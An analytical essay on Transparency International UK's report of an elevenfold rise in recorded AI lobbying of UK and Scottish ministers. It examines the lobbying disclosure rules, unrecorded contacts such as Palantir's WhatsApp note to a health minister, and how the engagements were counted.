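# The Elevenfold Rise in AI Lobbying of UK Ministers Reported by Transparency International UK

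## The finding and the argument built on it

On 12 November 2026 the anti-corruption charity Transparency International UK reported that recorded lobbying of UK ministers, Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament (MSPs) about artificial intelligence had grown about elevenfold in three years. *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026), by Tom Walker, gives figures of 42 engagements in 2022 and almost 500 in 2025, each a recorded contact between an outside interest and a minister or MSP. The charity expects the rise to reach fifteenfold by the end of 2026 if the trend holds. It also thinks the real total is "almost certainly higher", because much lobbying never reaches the public record.

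The number is a count of entries in official records that show AI as a subject of discussion, including but not limited to visits by AI companies. A trade union that asked a minister to slow the use of AI in hiring would add one to the total, as would a data-centre developer. The count also covers MSPs who hold no ministerial office, although the title mentions only ministers.

The charity uses this number to argue that industry is heard while the communities and workers who will live with the results mostly are not. It also argues that the UK and Scottish governments should tighten their disclosure rules. A reader could accept either the count or the charity's conclusions without accepting the other.

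### Transparency International UK

The charity is the UK chapter of the global movement Transparency International, according to *Transparency International UK*, a profile by the UNCAC Coalition, a network of anti-corruption groups. Transparency International UK's strategy to 2030, *Stopping corruption, promoting integrity*, traces the charity's work back to 1994 and describes a mix of impartial research and "constructive advocacy". The movement is best known for the Corruption Perceptions Index, which ranks countries by how corrupt experts and business leaders think their public sectors are. Transparency International UK's *Our Mission* puts the UK 20th in the 2025 index, with its lowest score so far; in 2021 it ranked just outside the top ten. The charity is fairly small, with income of about £3.0 million and spending of about £4.1 million in the year to March 2024, according to the Charity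 Commission's *Transparency International UK*.

Transparency International UK has long worked on lobbying. In 2026 it made a submission, *Lobbying disclosure and access government*, to the Ethics and Integrity Commission, the standards body that the UK set up in October 2025 and that spent part of 2026 reviewing the lobbying rules. The submission calls for a system that would show the public who is lobbying, when, how, why and about what. Its main proposal is a statutory register covering both in-house lobbyists, who work for the organisation they represent, and consultant lobbyists, who represent paying clients. The charity also wants stricter rules for members of the House of Lords with interests in lobbying firms, and for ministers and officials who leave government for industry.

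The commission reported on 9 July 2026 and recommended an overhaul. Transparency International UK and two allied groups welcomed the plan that day in a joint statement, Unlock Democracy's *Campaigners welcome blueprint to overhaul Britain's broken lobbying rules* (2026), and asked ministers to go further. Morning Star's *Government watchdog calls for lobbying crackdown* (2026) reported that Duncan Hames, Transparency International UK's director of policy, said the open question was whether ministers had the will to act. The November figures therefore came four months into a push for legislation that the charity supported. That support is a reason to look closely at what went into the count, but not to disbelieve the figures, which rest on public records that anyone can search.

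The charity also lobbies government itself and discloses this. In its *Advocacy Transparency Disclosure*, updated in July 2026, Transparency International UK lists contact with the Treasury, the Home Office, 10 Downing Street and ten other parts of the UK government, and says it reports its regulated lobbying in Scotland on the Scottish Lobbying Register. Hames is a former MP who worked as parliamentary aide to a deputy prime minister.

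### Who was in office

The count draws on two political systems, Westminster and Holyrood. Westminster is the seat of the UK Parliament. The prime minister chooses the UK Government's ministers, who run departments such as the Treasury. Holyrood, in Edinburgh, is the seat of the Scottish Parliament, whose 129 members (MSPs) make law for Scotland on matters that the UK Parliament has not reserved for itself. The Scottish Government answers to the Scottish Parliament and has its own ministers, but most MSPs are not ministers.

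Companies can also reach ministers through special advisers, the political appointees who advise them, and this route leaves little trace. Geoghegan (2026), in *The 700 freebies*, reports that special advisers accepted hospitality from companies, trade associations and lobbying firms more than 700 times after Labour came to power in 2024. The advisers declared every gift as the rules require, but no public record shows what they and their hosts discussed. The charity's count does not include meetings of this kind.

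The UK Government changed hands between the two years compared in the headline. Three Conservatives, Boris Johnson, Liz Truss and Rishi Sunak, served as prime minister in 2022, according to the government's list of *Past Prime Ministers*. Axios' *What to know about Keir Starmer, the U.K.'s new prime minister* (2024) reports that Labour won a landslide in July 2024, ending 14 years of Conservative government. Starmer was prime minister from 5 July 2024 to 20 July 2026, according to his official biography, *The Rt Hon Sir Keir Starmer KCB KC MP*. Andy Burnham, also Labour, succeeded him the same day. Burnham had become party leader four days earlier, according to his government page, *The Rt Hon Andy Burnham MP*.

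The 2022 figure therefore covers Conservative ministers at Westminster, and the 2025 figure covers Labour ones. New ministers bring new priorities and hold introductory meetings, which may account for some of the rise. In Edinburgh, the Scottish National Party governed throughout. The UK records the charity used end in late June 2026, a few weeks before Burnham became prime minister, so none of the UK meetings it found took place under him, though he now has to decide what to do about them.

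### Lobbying, access, influence and capture

Lobbying means trying to influence a public decision by communicating with the people who make it. Companies, unions, universities and charities all do it. The legal definitions are narrower and differ between Westminster and Scotland.

Access is the opportunity to put a case to a decision-maker, while influence is a change in a decision that would not have happened without the lobbying. For example, a data-centre company might get half an hour with an energy minister and ask for a cheaper connection to the electricity grid. If the minister listens, but the next morning signs unchanged a refusal that her officials had drafted a week before, the company has had access but no influence. Her department's transparency return, the published list of ministers' outside meetings, would contain the same entry whether she refused or granted the discount.

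If the draft had instead granted the discount all along, the company would get what it wanted a day after the meeting, and an outsider looking at the dates would naturally but wrongly credit the meeting. To establish influence, someone has to know what the minister would have done without the meeting, and a list of meetings doesn't show that.

Lobbying can also continue where ministers refuse to meet, so a lack of ministerial meetings is weak evidence that an industry isn't lobbying. The UK government avoids face-to-face contact with tobacco companies, but an earlier Transparency International UK analysis, *Behind closed doors*, found that four out of ten of the major tobacco and vaping firms had hired consultant lobbyists. At least nine firms had sent written evidence to the committee examining a bill that affected them.

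Policy capture is a more serious charge than influence. It means repeatedly steering public decisions away from the public interest and towards a particular interest. One successful request for a grid discount would not amount to capture, and might even be good policy. Campaigners tend to describe capture as a risk that narrow access creates. Spotlight on Corruption's *Levelling the playing field* (2025), for instance, argues that a wider evidence base would lower the risk of "policy capture by vested interests". Anyone who alleges that capture has already happened needs to show a pattern of decisions and explain what the public interest required in each. People who disagree about whether Britain should build more data centres will also disagree about what the public interest required.

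### Four premises and a conclusion

The charity published its finding as a news article and did not number its steps. Put in order, the reasoning runs like this:

- (A) Official records show only part of the lobbying that goes on.
- (B) Even the recorded part has multiplied.
- (C) The views that ministers and MSPs hear are lopsided, with those who stand to gain from AI heard far more than those who may bear its costs.
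- (D) Lopsided access skews decisions.
- Conclusion: both governments should close the gaps in disclosure, and communities and workers should have a voice alongside industry.

Transparency International UK argues that the records are incomplete because the disclosure rules omit, among other things, in-house lobbyists from the Westminster register and ministers' WhatsApp exchanges. This premise is the easiest to check because the rules are public.

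If the records miss many contacts, the true number is higher than the recorded number in every year, as the charity rightly says, but that doesn't show how fast the true number grew. If the records caught the same share of contacts in 2022 and 2025, real lobbying also rose elevenfold. It would have risen by less if departments became more likely to write "AI" in meeting descriptions over that period, and it could have risen by more if companies moved their conversations to WhatsApp.

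The evidence that the lobbying is lopsided is narrower than the evidence for the elevenfold rise. Part of it comes from a review of 103 Scottish meetings since 2022, in which advocates of more AI or more data centres far outnumbered people raising risks. The rest comes from separate research by Spotlight on Corruption, which found that most of those who lobbied the UK Government about data centres were businesses. Most of the meetings behind the elevenfold figure took place at Westminster, and their subjects ranged well beyond data centres.

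The charity words its last premise carefully, as a claim about likelihood. It argues that when ministers mostly hear from those who stand to benefit, their understanding of the risks "is likely to be skewed" and policy "risks serving vested interests". The mechanism is obvious, since a minister can hardly weigh an objection they have never heard. But ministers can also hear objections through their officials, public consultations, MPs and newspapers, so how much the imbalance in meetings matters depends on how well those other channels work. Even a complete count of meetings can't settle that, just as the diary entry in the grid example could not show what the minister would have decided anyway.

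The two halves of the conclusion need different premises. The case for disclosure rests mainly on the records being incomplete, along with a view about what the public is entitled to know. In its submission to the ethics commission, Transparency International UK argued that people need to see who has access in order to understand how government reaches its decisions and to trust them, and that openness helps to prevent and expose misconduct. Those reasons would hold even if AI lobbying had stayed at 42 engagements a year. They would also hold, with less force, if most meetings changed nothing, because the public cannot tell which ones did.

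The call to hear communities and workers depends much more on the imbalance and its effects. If the imbalance existed only in the recorded meetings, or made little difference to decisions, the call would rest on fairness, the principle that people who must live with a decision ought to be heard before ministers make it. Many readers will find that sufficient, but it is a different argument from the one about skewed policy, and evidence about meetings is less relevant to it.

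Although the elevenfold rise is prominent, it contributes less to the argument than the other three points. It makes the subject look urgent and shows that AI has become a regular item of ministerial business, but both recommendations would still hold if the true rise were sixfold.

### Replies from government and industry

The UK and Scottish Governments do not appear to have responded directly to the finding by early December 2026, and no AI company or trade body appears to have responded at all. Two earlier UK Government statements touch on the same complaint.

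In October 2026, Spotlight on Corruption published research on AI Growth Zones, areas the government has designated for AI data centres, with help on power and planning. The group found that senior officials and ministers had met many businesses, very few community groups and no environmental organisations. A government spokesperson responded that data centres should "deliver benefits for the communities that host them", and the government said it welcomed environmental groups' views, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's coverage, *Nonprofit Says Senior UK Officials Met 137 Businesses, No Environmental Groups* (2026). As Bot Mutiny reports it, this response does little to rebut the complaint, because the government can welcome groups' views without ever having met them.

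The other statement predates both pieces of research. On 12 January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, a minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, answered a parliamentary question about whether AI companies had made representations to ministers on the content or timing of a proposed AI bill. His answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was that the government engages with "a wide range of stakeholders", including AI companies, academics and civil society groups. He did not say how often it met each of them or what the companies had asked for. For details of ministers' meetings, he referred the questioner to the quarterly transparency returns, which the charity considers incomplete.

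## What the law counts as lobbying and what goes unrecorded

Westminster and Holyrood keep three public records of lobbying: the transparency returns that Narayan pointed his questioner to, the Register of Consultant Lobbyists and the Scottish Lobbying Register. Different people fill in each record using different definitions of lobbying, so a conversation about AI can appear in two of them, one or none. Transparency International UK's first premise is that much lobbying does not appear in any of them.

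### The transparency returns

Departments write the quarterly transparency returns without input from lobbyists. Each entry for a minister's meeting has columns for who attended and the purpose. Spotlight on Corruption (2026), in its response to the Ethics and Integrity Commission's lobbying review, lists who else the returns cover. They include directors general, who rank just below the civil servant in charge of a department, and some directors, mostly those responsible for finance, commercial work or a particular project. They include special advisers only when the advisers meet senior media executives, so an adviser's meeting with the head of a chip maker does not appear.

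The duty to publish meetings comes from the Ministerial Code, the prime minister's rulebook for ministers, not from an Act of Parliament. The prime minister can sanction a minister who breaks the code, but no regulator fines a department for leaving out a meeting.

An annex to Transparency International UK's submission to the commission, *Lobbying, Disclosure and Access to Government*, quotes government guidance from December 2023 that departments should report formal meetings held by video or audio link, as well as phone calls that take the place of official meetings. The guidance has no rule for WhatsApp, and Transparency International UK adds that ministers need not report impromptu phone calls or emails either.

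That guidance was issued between the two years in the headline comparison. If it led departments to list calls they would have left out in 2022, part of the elevenfold rise reflects better record-keeping. The effect may be small, since officials don't always follow new guidance, but it would make the recorded growth larger than the real growth.

Departments have become more punctual, and all four quarters of 2025 met the government's own deadlines, according to Transparency International UK's *Lobbying, Disclosure and Access to Government* (2026), the main text of the same submission. Local Government Lawyer reports that research for the commission also found some improvement under Labour, along with "enormous room for improvement". That research was carried out by Spotlight on Corruption, Transparency International UK and Unlock Democracy, which were already campaigning for reform. One of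 the complaints is easy to verify, though. Spotlight on Corruption estimates that each release is scattered across about 250 spreadsheets and 100 web pages, so anyone who wants to find every meeting about AI has to gather them all.

### The Register of Consultant Lobbyists

The *Transparency of Lobbying, Non-Party Campaigning and Trade Union Administration Act 2014* set up the consultant register. The Act covers oral or written communications made personally to a minister or a permanent secretary, the civil servant who runs a department, about legislation, policy, a contract, a grant, a licence or any other function of government. People who make such communications must register only if they do so as a business, for payment, on behalf of someone else, and are registered for VAT, the UK's sales tax.

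The legal definition covers lobbying by many means and in many settings. Under the Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists' *Guidance from the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists* (2025), a text to a minister's phone counts even if the minister never opens it, and so does a chance encounter at a party conference. If a minister makes the first approach, the consultant must still register any lobbying that follows. But neither the consultant nor the client has to report a letter that the consultant drafts and the client sends, as long as the consultant has no visible part in sending it. The rules also don't cover anything a consultant puts to a special adviser.

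The definition is much narrower about who has to register. Schedule 1 to the Act, *Carrying on the business of consultant lobbying* (2016), exempts employees who speak for their employer, which excludes every in-house lobbyist. It also exempts firms that do mainly other work and lobby only incidentally to it. A body that represents a particular group and is funded mainly by that group is exempt too, if lobbying is only an incidental part of what it does. A trade association for data-centre operators could well qualify for this last exemption.

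The VAT condition exempts small firms, because a business with a turnover below £90,000 need not register for VAT. Harry Rich, a former registrar, told MPs that "you can do an awful lot of lobbying for £90,000", according to Spotlight on Corruption. Some foreign firms are also exempt. The registrar's office decided that Global Counsel MENA, a firm connected with the London lobbyists Global Counsel, did not have to register as a lobbyist because it was not based in the UK.

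Registered lobbyists must file a return within two weeks of the end of each quarter, naming each client that they lobbied for or that paid them to lobby. The 2014 Act requires no other details of the lobbying itself, such as the minister, the date or the subject. A firm that sent one text about AI for a client would file the same information as a firm that took its client to see five ministers.

Lobbying without registering is a criminal offence, punishable by a fine. The registrar can instead impose a civil penalty of up to £7,500. Spotlight on Corruption reports that about one in 25 of the registrar's investigations between 2019 and 2024 ended in a sanction, and suspects that loopholes hinder the registrar. The rate would also be low if most of the firms investigated had complied with the law.

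The government meant the two Westminster records to work together, as Transparency International UK explained in evidence to an earlier review of the Act. If a department's return showed that a minister had met a lobbying firm, the register would show whom the firm was working for. But a firm might list forty clients for that quarter, and a reader could not tell which of them the meeting was about.

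The first gap the charity mentions at Westminster is that in-house lobbyists don't have to register, but this has little effect on the elevenfold figure. The charity counted meetings, which the consultant register doesn't list. When an AI company's own head of policy formally meets a minister, nothing appears in the register, but the department's return should still list the meeting. The exemption does deprive the public of a second account, written by the lobbyists, which could reveal calls and messages that departments have no duty to list.

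### The Scottish Lobbying Register

In Scotland, lobbyists have the duty to report. The Lobbying (Scotland) Act 2016 requires both in-house and consultant lobbyists to report individual contacts, and what they hoped to achieve by them, twice a year. In its comparison of registers in different countries, Transparency International UK lists ministers, MSPs and special advisers among the people whose contacts with lobbyists count.

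The Scottish Act covers fewer forms of contact than its Westminster counterpart. It applies to face-to-face conversations, including those by video, but not to written messages or voice calls. Campaigners call this the Zoom loophole, because a lobbyist who speaks to a minister by video must declare the conversation, but not if the camera is off. Transparency International UK contrasts this with Ireland, Canada, the United States and the rest of the UK, whose lobbying laws have no such gap. It also objects that the Scottish rules exclude meetings with senior civil servants, and that with six months between reports, a government can take a major decision before anyone can see who argued for it.

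Scotland records far more lobbying of backbenchers than Westminster does. A company that lobbies a backbench MSP face to face has to report it. Nobody has to report a meeting with a backbench MP, although Spotlight on Corruption notes that a few MPs, such as Siân Berry, have begun to publish their own meetings. Transparency International UK could therefore count meetings with backbench MSPs but not with backbench MPs.

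### The same contacts under each set of rules

The table shows whether each contact should be entered in a public record if AI policy was discussed. In the consultant register, an entry is only the client's name, listed for that quarter.

| Contact | Transparency returns | Register of Consultant Lobbyists | Scottish Lobbying Register |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house lobbyist meets a minister in person | Yes | No | Yes |
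| Scheduled video call with a minister, camera off | Yes | If a registered consultant makes it | No |
| WhatsApp message to a minister | No | If a registered consultant sends it | No |
| Meeting with a special adviser | Only for senior media executives | No | Yes |
| Meeting with a senior official | Down to directors general and some directors | If a registered consultant meets a permanent secretary or equivalent | Generally no |
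| Chat with a minister at a party conference | Often not | If a registered consultant is lobbying | Yes |

At Westminster, the department should list a meeting and a consultant must register any lobbying that takes place in it, no matter who asked for the meeting.

At Westminster, an in-house lobbyist can text or WhatsApp a minister, or meet a special adviser, without the contact being publicly recorded. In Scotland, the meeting with the adviser would go on the lobbying register, but a phone call or WhatsApp message to a minister would not.

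### Palantir's messages to a health minister

In early February 2026 a senior executive at Palantir, an American data company, sent a briefing note over WhatsApp to Zubir Ahmed, then a health minister. Palantir runs the NHS Federated Data Platform, which connects data held by different parts of the health service. When the platform was set up in 2023, ministers told MPs it would not include records kept by GPs (family doctors).

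The executive wanted ministers to reconsider. In the note, quoted in Campbell (2026), *WhatsApps show Palantir lobbying to include GP data*, the executive called the logic of joining up primary data (GP records) and secondary data (mostly from hospitals) "unarguable". The executive conceded that the politics was "not straightforward", because the previous government had ruled GP data out, and advised Ahmed to "get ahead of and explain" the change before opponents could exploit it. Other messages sent to Ahmed's phone contained repeated requests for meetings.

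Foxglove, the non-profit where Campbell works, obtained the messages, and the Guardian reported them on 9 November 2026, three days before Transparency International UK published its AI figures. The charity says the messages became public only through a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone the right to ask public bodies for information they hold.

Foxglove campaigns to remove Palantir from the NHS, and its account includes no reply from Palantir or Ahmed. Campbell describes the note as "kept secret" and sees it as evidence of privileged access. The passages he quotes could also be read as a supplier's case for wider use of its product, with some political advice. His account does not show that Ahmed acted on the note. In early November the government was still reviewing Palantir's contract.

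The charity's first premise does not depend on which reading is fairer. The consultant register did not apply because the sender worked for Palantir, and the department had no duty to list the note because it was a message, not a meeting. If Palantir had paid a registered consultant to send the same note, the register would have shown Palantir as a client in the first quarter of 2026 but would not have mentioned Ahmed or GP records.

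Spotlight on Corruption points to government guidance from 2023 under which ministers and officials should keep records of WhatsApp messages, which the public can then request. But someone has to suspect that a message exists before they ask for it. In 2021 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, an official advisory body, recommended that departments publish informal lobbying that was "serious, premeditated, and credible". The government did not adopt that test, which a prepared briefing note from a major NHS supplier would easily have met.

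### Varun Chandra's meetings with technology companies

Varun Chandra was Keir Starmer's chief business adviser and a trade envoy to the United States. Between October 2024 and October 2025 he held 16 meetings with senior figures from American technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Oracle, according to Diya TV. The government did not disclose the meetings at the time. Records released under freedom of information law show that Chandra and the executives discussed AI, regulation and trade, and that at least once he offered to help arrange direct access to the prime minister.

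The Guardian reported Chandra's meetings with technology companies in May 2026. Transparency International UK says that none of them appears in its count. This is to be expected, because the returns leave out advisers' meetings with such companies and the consultant register leaves out advisers altogether. Ministers could extend the register to advisers by regulation under the 2014 Act, but they have not done so. If Chandra had been advising Scotland's first minister, the companies would have had to report any lobbying they did in person or on a video call.

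Even if all 16 meetings had taken place in 2025 and concerned AI, they would have added only about 3 per cent to that year's total of almost 500. But Chandra was just one adviser, and a meeting with the prime minister's chief business adviser would count the same as a courtesy call on a junior minister. His offer of access also shows how an unrecorded meeting can lead to a recorded one. If the prime minister had then met the executive, the return would have listed that meeting without showing how it came about.

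Both cases became public because someone asked for documents, and people tend to ask about famous companies and powerful officials. Transparency International UK cites older examples, including Greensill Capital, a finance company for which a former prime minister had lobbied, and notes that they came to light through journalists rather than official records. Such examples show that important contacts go unrecorded, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens, because nobody reports on the weeks when a minister received no lobbying messages.

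### How much an entry tells the public

Even when a contact is recorded, the public may not learn that it concerned AI. Transparency International UK found that the average Westminster entry in the second half of 2025 described the purpose of a meeting in 11 words, down from 13 in comparable data for 2024. The average entry in the Scottish register over the same months was 118 words long. The charity admits that word counts are a crude measure, but the longer Scottish entries usually explain why a meeting took place, what the participants discussed and what they agreed.

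Some of the most common descriptions of Westminster ministers' meetings in 2025 were "to discuss the industrial strategy", "to discuss trade strategy" and "introductory meeting". An AI company could discuss data centres at a meeting described this way, and a reader looking for meetings about AI would not find it. Spotlight on Corruption looked at 3,326 meetings held by Treasury ministers between 2019 and 2024. Departments had described 183 of them simply as "to discuss financial services", 59 as an introductory meeting and 29 as a general discussion, together about 8 per cent of the total. Guidance from 2024 discourages such phrases, but departments still use them.

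Scottish entries contain more than ten times as many words as Westminster entries, so a reader is more likely to find AI mentioned in a Scottish entry than in a Westminster entry about a similar conversation. The recorded totals therefore can't show which government hears more about AI. Fuller descriptions are unlikely to explain the recent growth, because departments' descriptions fell from 13 words in 2024 to 11 in late 2025. Departments may still have used the word "AI" more often within those 11 words.

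The Scottish entries also have a weakness, because lobbyists write them. A company can present its case in the most public-spirited terms and leave out the awkward part of the conversation. A civil servant's description may be short, but at least the lobbyist didn't write it. Spotlight on Corruption suggests that the government should describe each meeting and the lobbyist should then confirm the description, which would give readers some protection against both problems.

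### The claim that the register covers 4 per cent of lobbyists

Campaigners often illustrate the weakness of the consultant register with the claim that at most 4 per cent of the organisations in departments' transparency returns are on it. Transparency International UK makes this claim in its November article. The figure comes from 2020 records, and in its submission to the Ethics and Integrity Commission the charity itself calls it "inconclusive" because the analysis was so difficult.

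Matching names in the departments' returns to names on the register is difficult. Transparency International UK says a researcher has to download and clean every department's returns, then separate people or organisations listed in the same cell. Software then looks for names in the returns that nearly match names on the register, and the researcher checks each consultant by hand. Any missed match makes the register's share look smaller than it is, so "at most" is a strong claim for a result that the charity elsewhere calls inconclusive.

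The 4 per cent figure is often given without that caution, as in an earlier paragraph of the same submission, which states that the register covers at most 4 per cent of lobbyists. Spotlight on Corruption writes that it covers "just 4% of lobbyists in the UK" and cites a Transparency International UK page from September 2015, five months after registration became compulsory. In the Ethics and Integrity Commission's *A trustworthy government must embrace openness* of 22 October 2026, the commission's chair, Doug Chalmers, called for a register of all lobbying. He wrote that the commission had heard that consultant lobbyists were responsible for 4 to 6 per cent of lobbying.

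These versions measure different things. Suppose 100 organisations met ministers last year and four of them were on the register. One of the four might have lobbied for thirty clients, while many of the other 96 might have been schools or hospitals that met a minister once. The four registered organisations would be 4 per cent of the total but could account for a much larger share of the contacts. Working out consultants' share of all lobbying would also require counting unrecorded texts, calls and adviser meetings.

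Whatever the exact figure, a register that leaves out everyone who lobbies for their own employer will miss most companies, unions and charities. The 4 per cent is a rough estimate of the share of organisations in the 2020 returns that were on the register. It doesn't measure how much AI lobbying the elevenfold figure missed, because that figure is based on the returns, which include in-house lobbyists' meetings with ministers.

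### What the gaps prove

Transparency International UK's first premise is sound, because the rules leave out whole kinds of contact, and the Palantir and Chandra cases show that large technology companies have used these to discuss important matters. The true number of AI contacts in 2025 was therefore higher than the recorded number, but we can't estimate how much higher from a few exposed cases.

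The growth rate is even less certain, because the published records are consistent with very different amounts of unrecorded contact. If 400 contacts about AI went unrecorded in each year, the true total would have risen from 442 in 2022 to about 900 in 2025, only doubling. If 42 went unrecorded in 2022 and 840 in 2025, the total would have risen from 84 to about 1,340, or sixteenfold.

The recorded rise may overstate the real one, because the 2023 guidance on remote meetings may have brought calls into the returns that would previously have been left out. But the companies that Chandra met had easy access to an adviser whose meetings nobody had to publish, and if such contacts grew faster than formal meetings, the record understates the rise. Freedom of information requests for the same few ministers' and advisers' contacts in 2022 and 2025 would give a rough idea of which effect was larger.

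## How AI-related meetings were counted and why the number rose

The charity's second premise is that recorded lobbying about AI has multiplied, from 42 engagements with ministers and MSPs in 2022 to "almost 500" in 2025. If the 2025 total was 500, it was nearly twelve times the 2022 total, and the increase of 458 was nearly eleven times that total, which is probably where "eleven-fold" comes from. The count more than doubled each year on average, rising from less than one engagement a week to between nine and ten.

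The projected fifteenfold rise by the end of 2026 implies about 630 engagements, only about a quarter more than in 2025, so the charity expects growth to slow sharply. Another year at the earlier pace would have taken the total past 1,100. The projection is based on half a year of Westminster records, and the change of prime minister in July 2026 could raise or lower the count for the second half. New ministers hold many meetings, but departments often describe them as introductory without mentioning a subject.

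The count includes backbench MSPs as well as ministers, but excluding Scotland would barely change the growth. Even if all 103 Scottish meetings since 2022 had taken place in 2025, and all 42 engagements in 2022 had been at Westminster, the Westminster total would still have risen from 42 to about 400, or more than ninefold.

### How the charity built the count

Transparency International UK compiled over 1,000 departmental releases, going back to 2012, into a free database called Open Access, according to Whiffen, a researcher at the charity. The charity added the Scottish Lobbying Register in February 2025 (Swann, 2025).

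A person or program then has to decide which entries are about AI. Transparency International UK writes that it "identified every AI-related meeting" since 2012, but it does not give its criteria alongside the figures. The best guide to its usual method is *Power Politics* (2025), its paper on climate lobbying.

For that paper, the charity used machine learning and generative AI to tag meetings about climate, defence, housing or health. Where an entry listed several lobbyists or several politicians, the charity split it into separate rows. It then merged different versions of the same name, such as "BP PLC" and "British Petroleum". Software sorted the lobbyists into types, such as companies and trade associations, and people checked the results.

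Splitting meetings into separate engagements affects the totals most. In the climate paper, an engagement is one lobbyist's interaction with one politician, so a single meeting can produce several. If two record companies met two ministers together, the charity would count four engagements.

AI was not one of the four topics, so the charity needed a new tag or search for its November figures. It may well have kept the rest of the method, since it again gives the headline total in "engagements". But it calls the 103 Scottish contacts "meetings", so it may not have counted everything the same way.

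Any method of sorting thousands of short descriptions will make mistakes. If the charity missed the same share of AI meetings in both years, the growth rate would be unaffected. But because the 2022 count was only 42, errors in that year affect the ratio far more than errors in 2025. Finding ten more entries for 2025 would raise the ratio from 11.9 to 12.1, while ten more for 2022 would cut it to 9.6.

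Missed entries are unlikely to account for the rise. Even if the charity had overlooked half of the 2022 entries and none of the 2025 ones, the corrected count would still have grown about sixfold.

### Classifying real entries

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) listed its ministers' meetings for October to December 2025 in 223 rows. The stated purpose mentions AI in 75 of them, about a third. The table shows how one might classify seven entries from this return and the Department for Business and Trade's return for the same months (DBT, 2026).

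| Visitor | Stated purpose | AI-related? | AI company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | AI infrastructure | Yes | Yes |
| Universal Music Group | AI and copyright | Yes | No |
| Trades Union Congress | AI and the labour market | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Regulatory reform, AI investment and two employment topics | Yes, in part | Among other businesses |
| Microsoft | Introductory meeting on the "UK Tech landscape" | Not on the record | Among other businesses |
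| Wayve | Its work across the UK | Not on the record | Yes |
| Rezolve AI | The business and cryptocurrency environment | Not on the record | Yes |

CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, belongs in the count under any sensible rule. Most readers would picture a visit like this one when they read about AI lobbying.

Universal Music also belongs in the count, though it is not part of the AI industry. Record companies want AI developers to pay for the music they train their systems on. Liz Kendall, the science secretary, had seven AI-related entries that quarter. Three were meetings about copyright with Universal, Sony Music and Elton John, and a fourth was with the Trades Union Congress, which represents unions. So more than half of these entries were with people outside the AI industry, some of whom had reason to ask for limits on it.

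A search for "AI" would miss Kendall's meeting with Microsoft on 6 October, even though Microsoft is one of the world's largest investors in AI and the subject very probably came up. The search would find a meeting two months later, when her junior minister Kanishka Narayan met Microsoft "to discuss AI and Microsoft's recent investment in the UK". The two meetings may have covered different subjects, or the ministers' offices may just have described them differently.

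Wayve develops AI for self-driving cars, so its work across the UK is almost certainly work on AI, but a reader has to know that already. A charity researcher or a language model might make that connection and include the meeting, but a simple word search would leave it out. If the search also covered visitors' names, it would wrongly include Rezolve AI's meeting about cryptocurrency. If it ignored capital letters and matched "ai" inside longer words, it would also include Kendall's meeting with the consumer champion Martin Lewis about "telecoms retail pricing".

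Meetings about data centres are harder to classify. DESNZ (2025), the energy department, recorded a meeting between its minister Philip Hunt and the Ellison Institute of Technology about small nuclear reactors and data centres. AI is a large part of why data centres need so much new power, but they also store photographs and run payroll systems. If the charity counted every data-centre meeting as AI-related, its total would be higher than if it required a mention of AI. The choice could also affect the growth rate, because ministers probably discussed data centres more often in 2025 than in 2022.

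Some meetings counted as AI-related only because their entries used a stock phrase. Of Narayan's 62 AI-related entries in the quarter, 19 contain the words "the UK's AI ecosystem". Those 19 include meetings with the investment firm Greylock Partners, the bank Lazard and Amazon Web Services. If his office had written "tech ecosystem" instead, the department would have had 56 AI-related entries rather than 75.

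### Meetings and attendees

On 17 November 2025 Peter Kyle, the business secretary, took part in what his department called a "fireside chat" on trade with the European Union. The entry for it names 47 companies and doesn't mention AI, so the event shouldn't be in the charity's count. But if an official had added "and AI" to the description, it could have counted as 47 engagements, more than the charity found in all of 2022.

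The science department has a smaller example that does concern AI. On 27 November Kendall met a group to discuss training 7.5 million people in AI skills. The entry is a single row with 14 names, including Barclays, Google and Microsoft. It lists the software company Intuit twice and includes Skills England, a government body. The charity could have counted that meeting as one, 12, 13 or 14, depending on how carefully it cleaned the data.

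On the previous day, the same department used ten rows for Kendall's discussions with companies and trade groups about the Budget. Sage, another software company, appears in two of them. The rows have the same date and purpose, so they could record one gathering, a series of calls or something in between. Counting rows gives ten for the Budget and one for AI skills, although more organisations took part in the AI skills discussion.

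Official guidance allows some of this variation. The Cabinet Office's *Ministers' overseas travel and meetings* (2025) tells departments to list every organisation at a roundtable, but lets them use a collective name where a full list would be impracticable. In October 2025 Patrick Vallance, the science minister, asked "Russell Group universities and Universities UK" for views on a strategy for AI in science. The Russell Group has 24 members, but the entry does not show how many attended.

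The guidance also says that when ministers from two departments attend the same meeting, their offices should agree on the purpose and the list of attendees, and each department then publishes its own entry. Even within the science department, the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li appears under both Kendall and Narayan on 4 November, with the same purpose. She may have met them together, in which case a single meeting would count as two engagements.

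Roundtables can make a count of attendees much larger than a count of meetings. Spotlight on Corruption's *Levelling the playing field Appendices* (2025) counted 723 meetings held by science ministers between April 2023 and June 2024, with 2,489 attending individuals and organisations, or about 3.4 per meeting. At the business department, 2,101 meetings involved 6,974 attendees, or about 3.3 per meeting.

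The gap was much smaller for the science department's AI-related entries in late 2025. Most of them name a single visitor, and splitting the 75 rows by name would give only about 90 engagements. If other departments' AI meetings followed the same pattern, the 2025 total would not depend much on whether rows or names were counted. The choice could still matter for 2022, because one roundtable with 14 names would have accounted for a third of that year's 42 engagements. Without it, the rise would have been almost eighteenfold.

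Scottish records raise a similar problem, because a lobbyist and a minister can disagree about whether they met. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Lobbying Register meetings*, a response to a freedom of information request, covers contacts with the oil company BP in 2022. The government had no record of a meeting between BP and the minister Richard Lochhead on 9 March, although another minister had met the company that day. On 17 March Lochhead attended an event where several companies, including BP, were present, but the government did not treat this as a meeting. Anyone who counts meetings from the register will include such contacts unless they check each one with the minister's office.

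### How large a total of 500 is

Growth in AI meetings would mean less if ministers' meetings on all subjects had grown at the same rate. Dividing the AI total by the total for all subjects would test this, but no overall total appears to be available for 2022 or 2025. The nearest figure comes from Transparency International UK (2020), whose database held more than 60,000 ministerial meetings from 2012 to March 2020, or roughly 7,000 a year.

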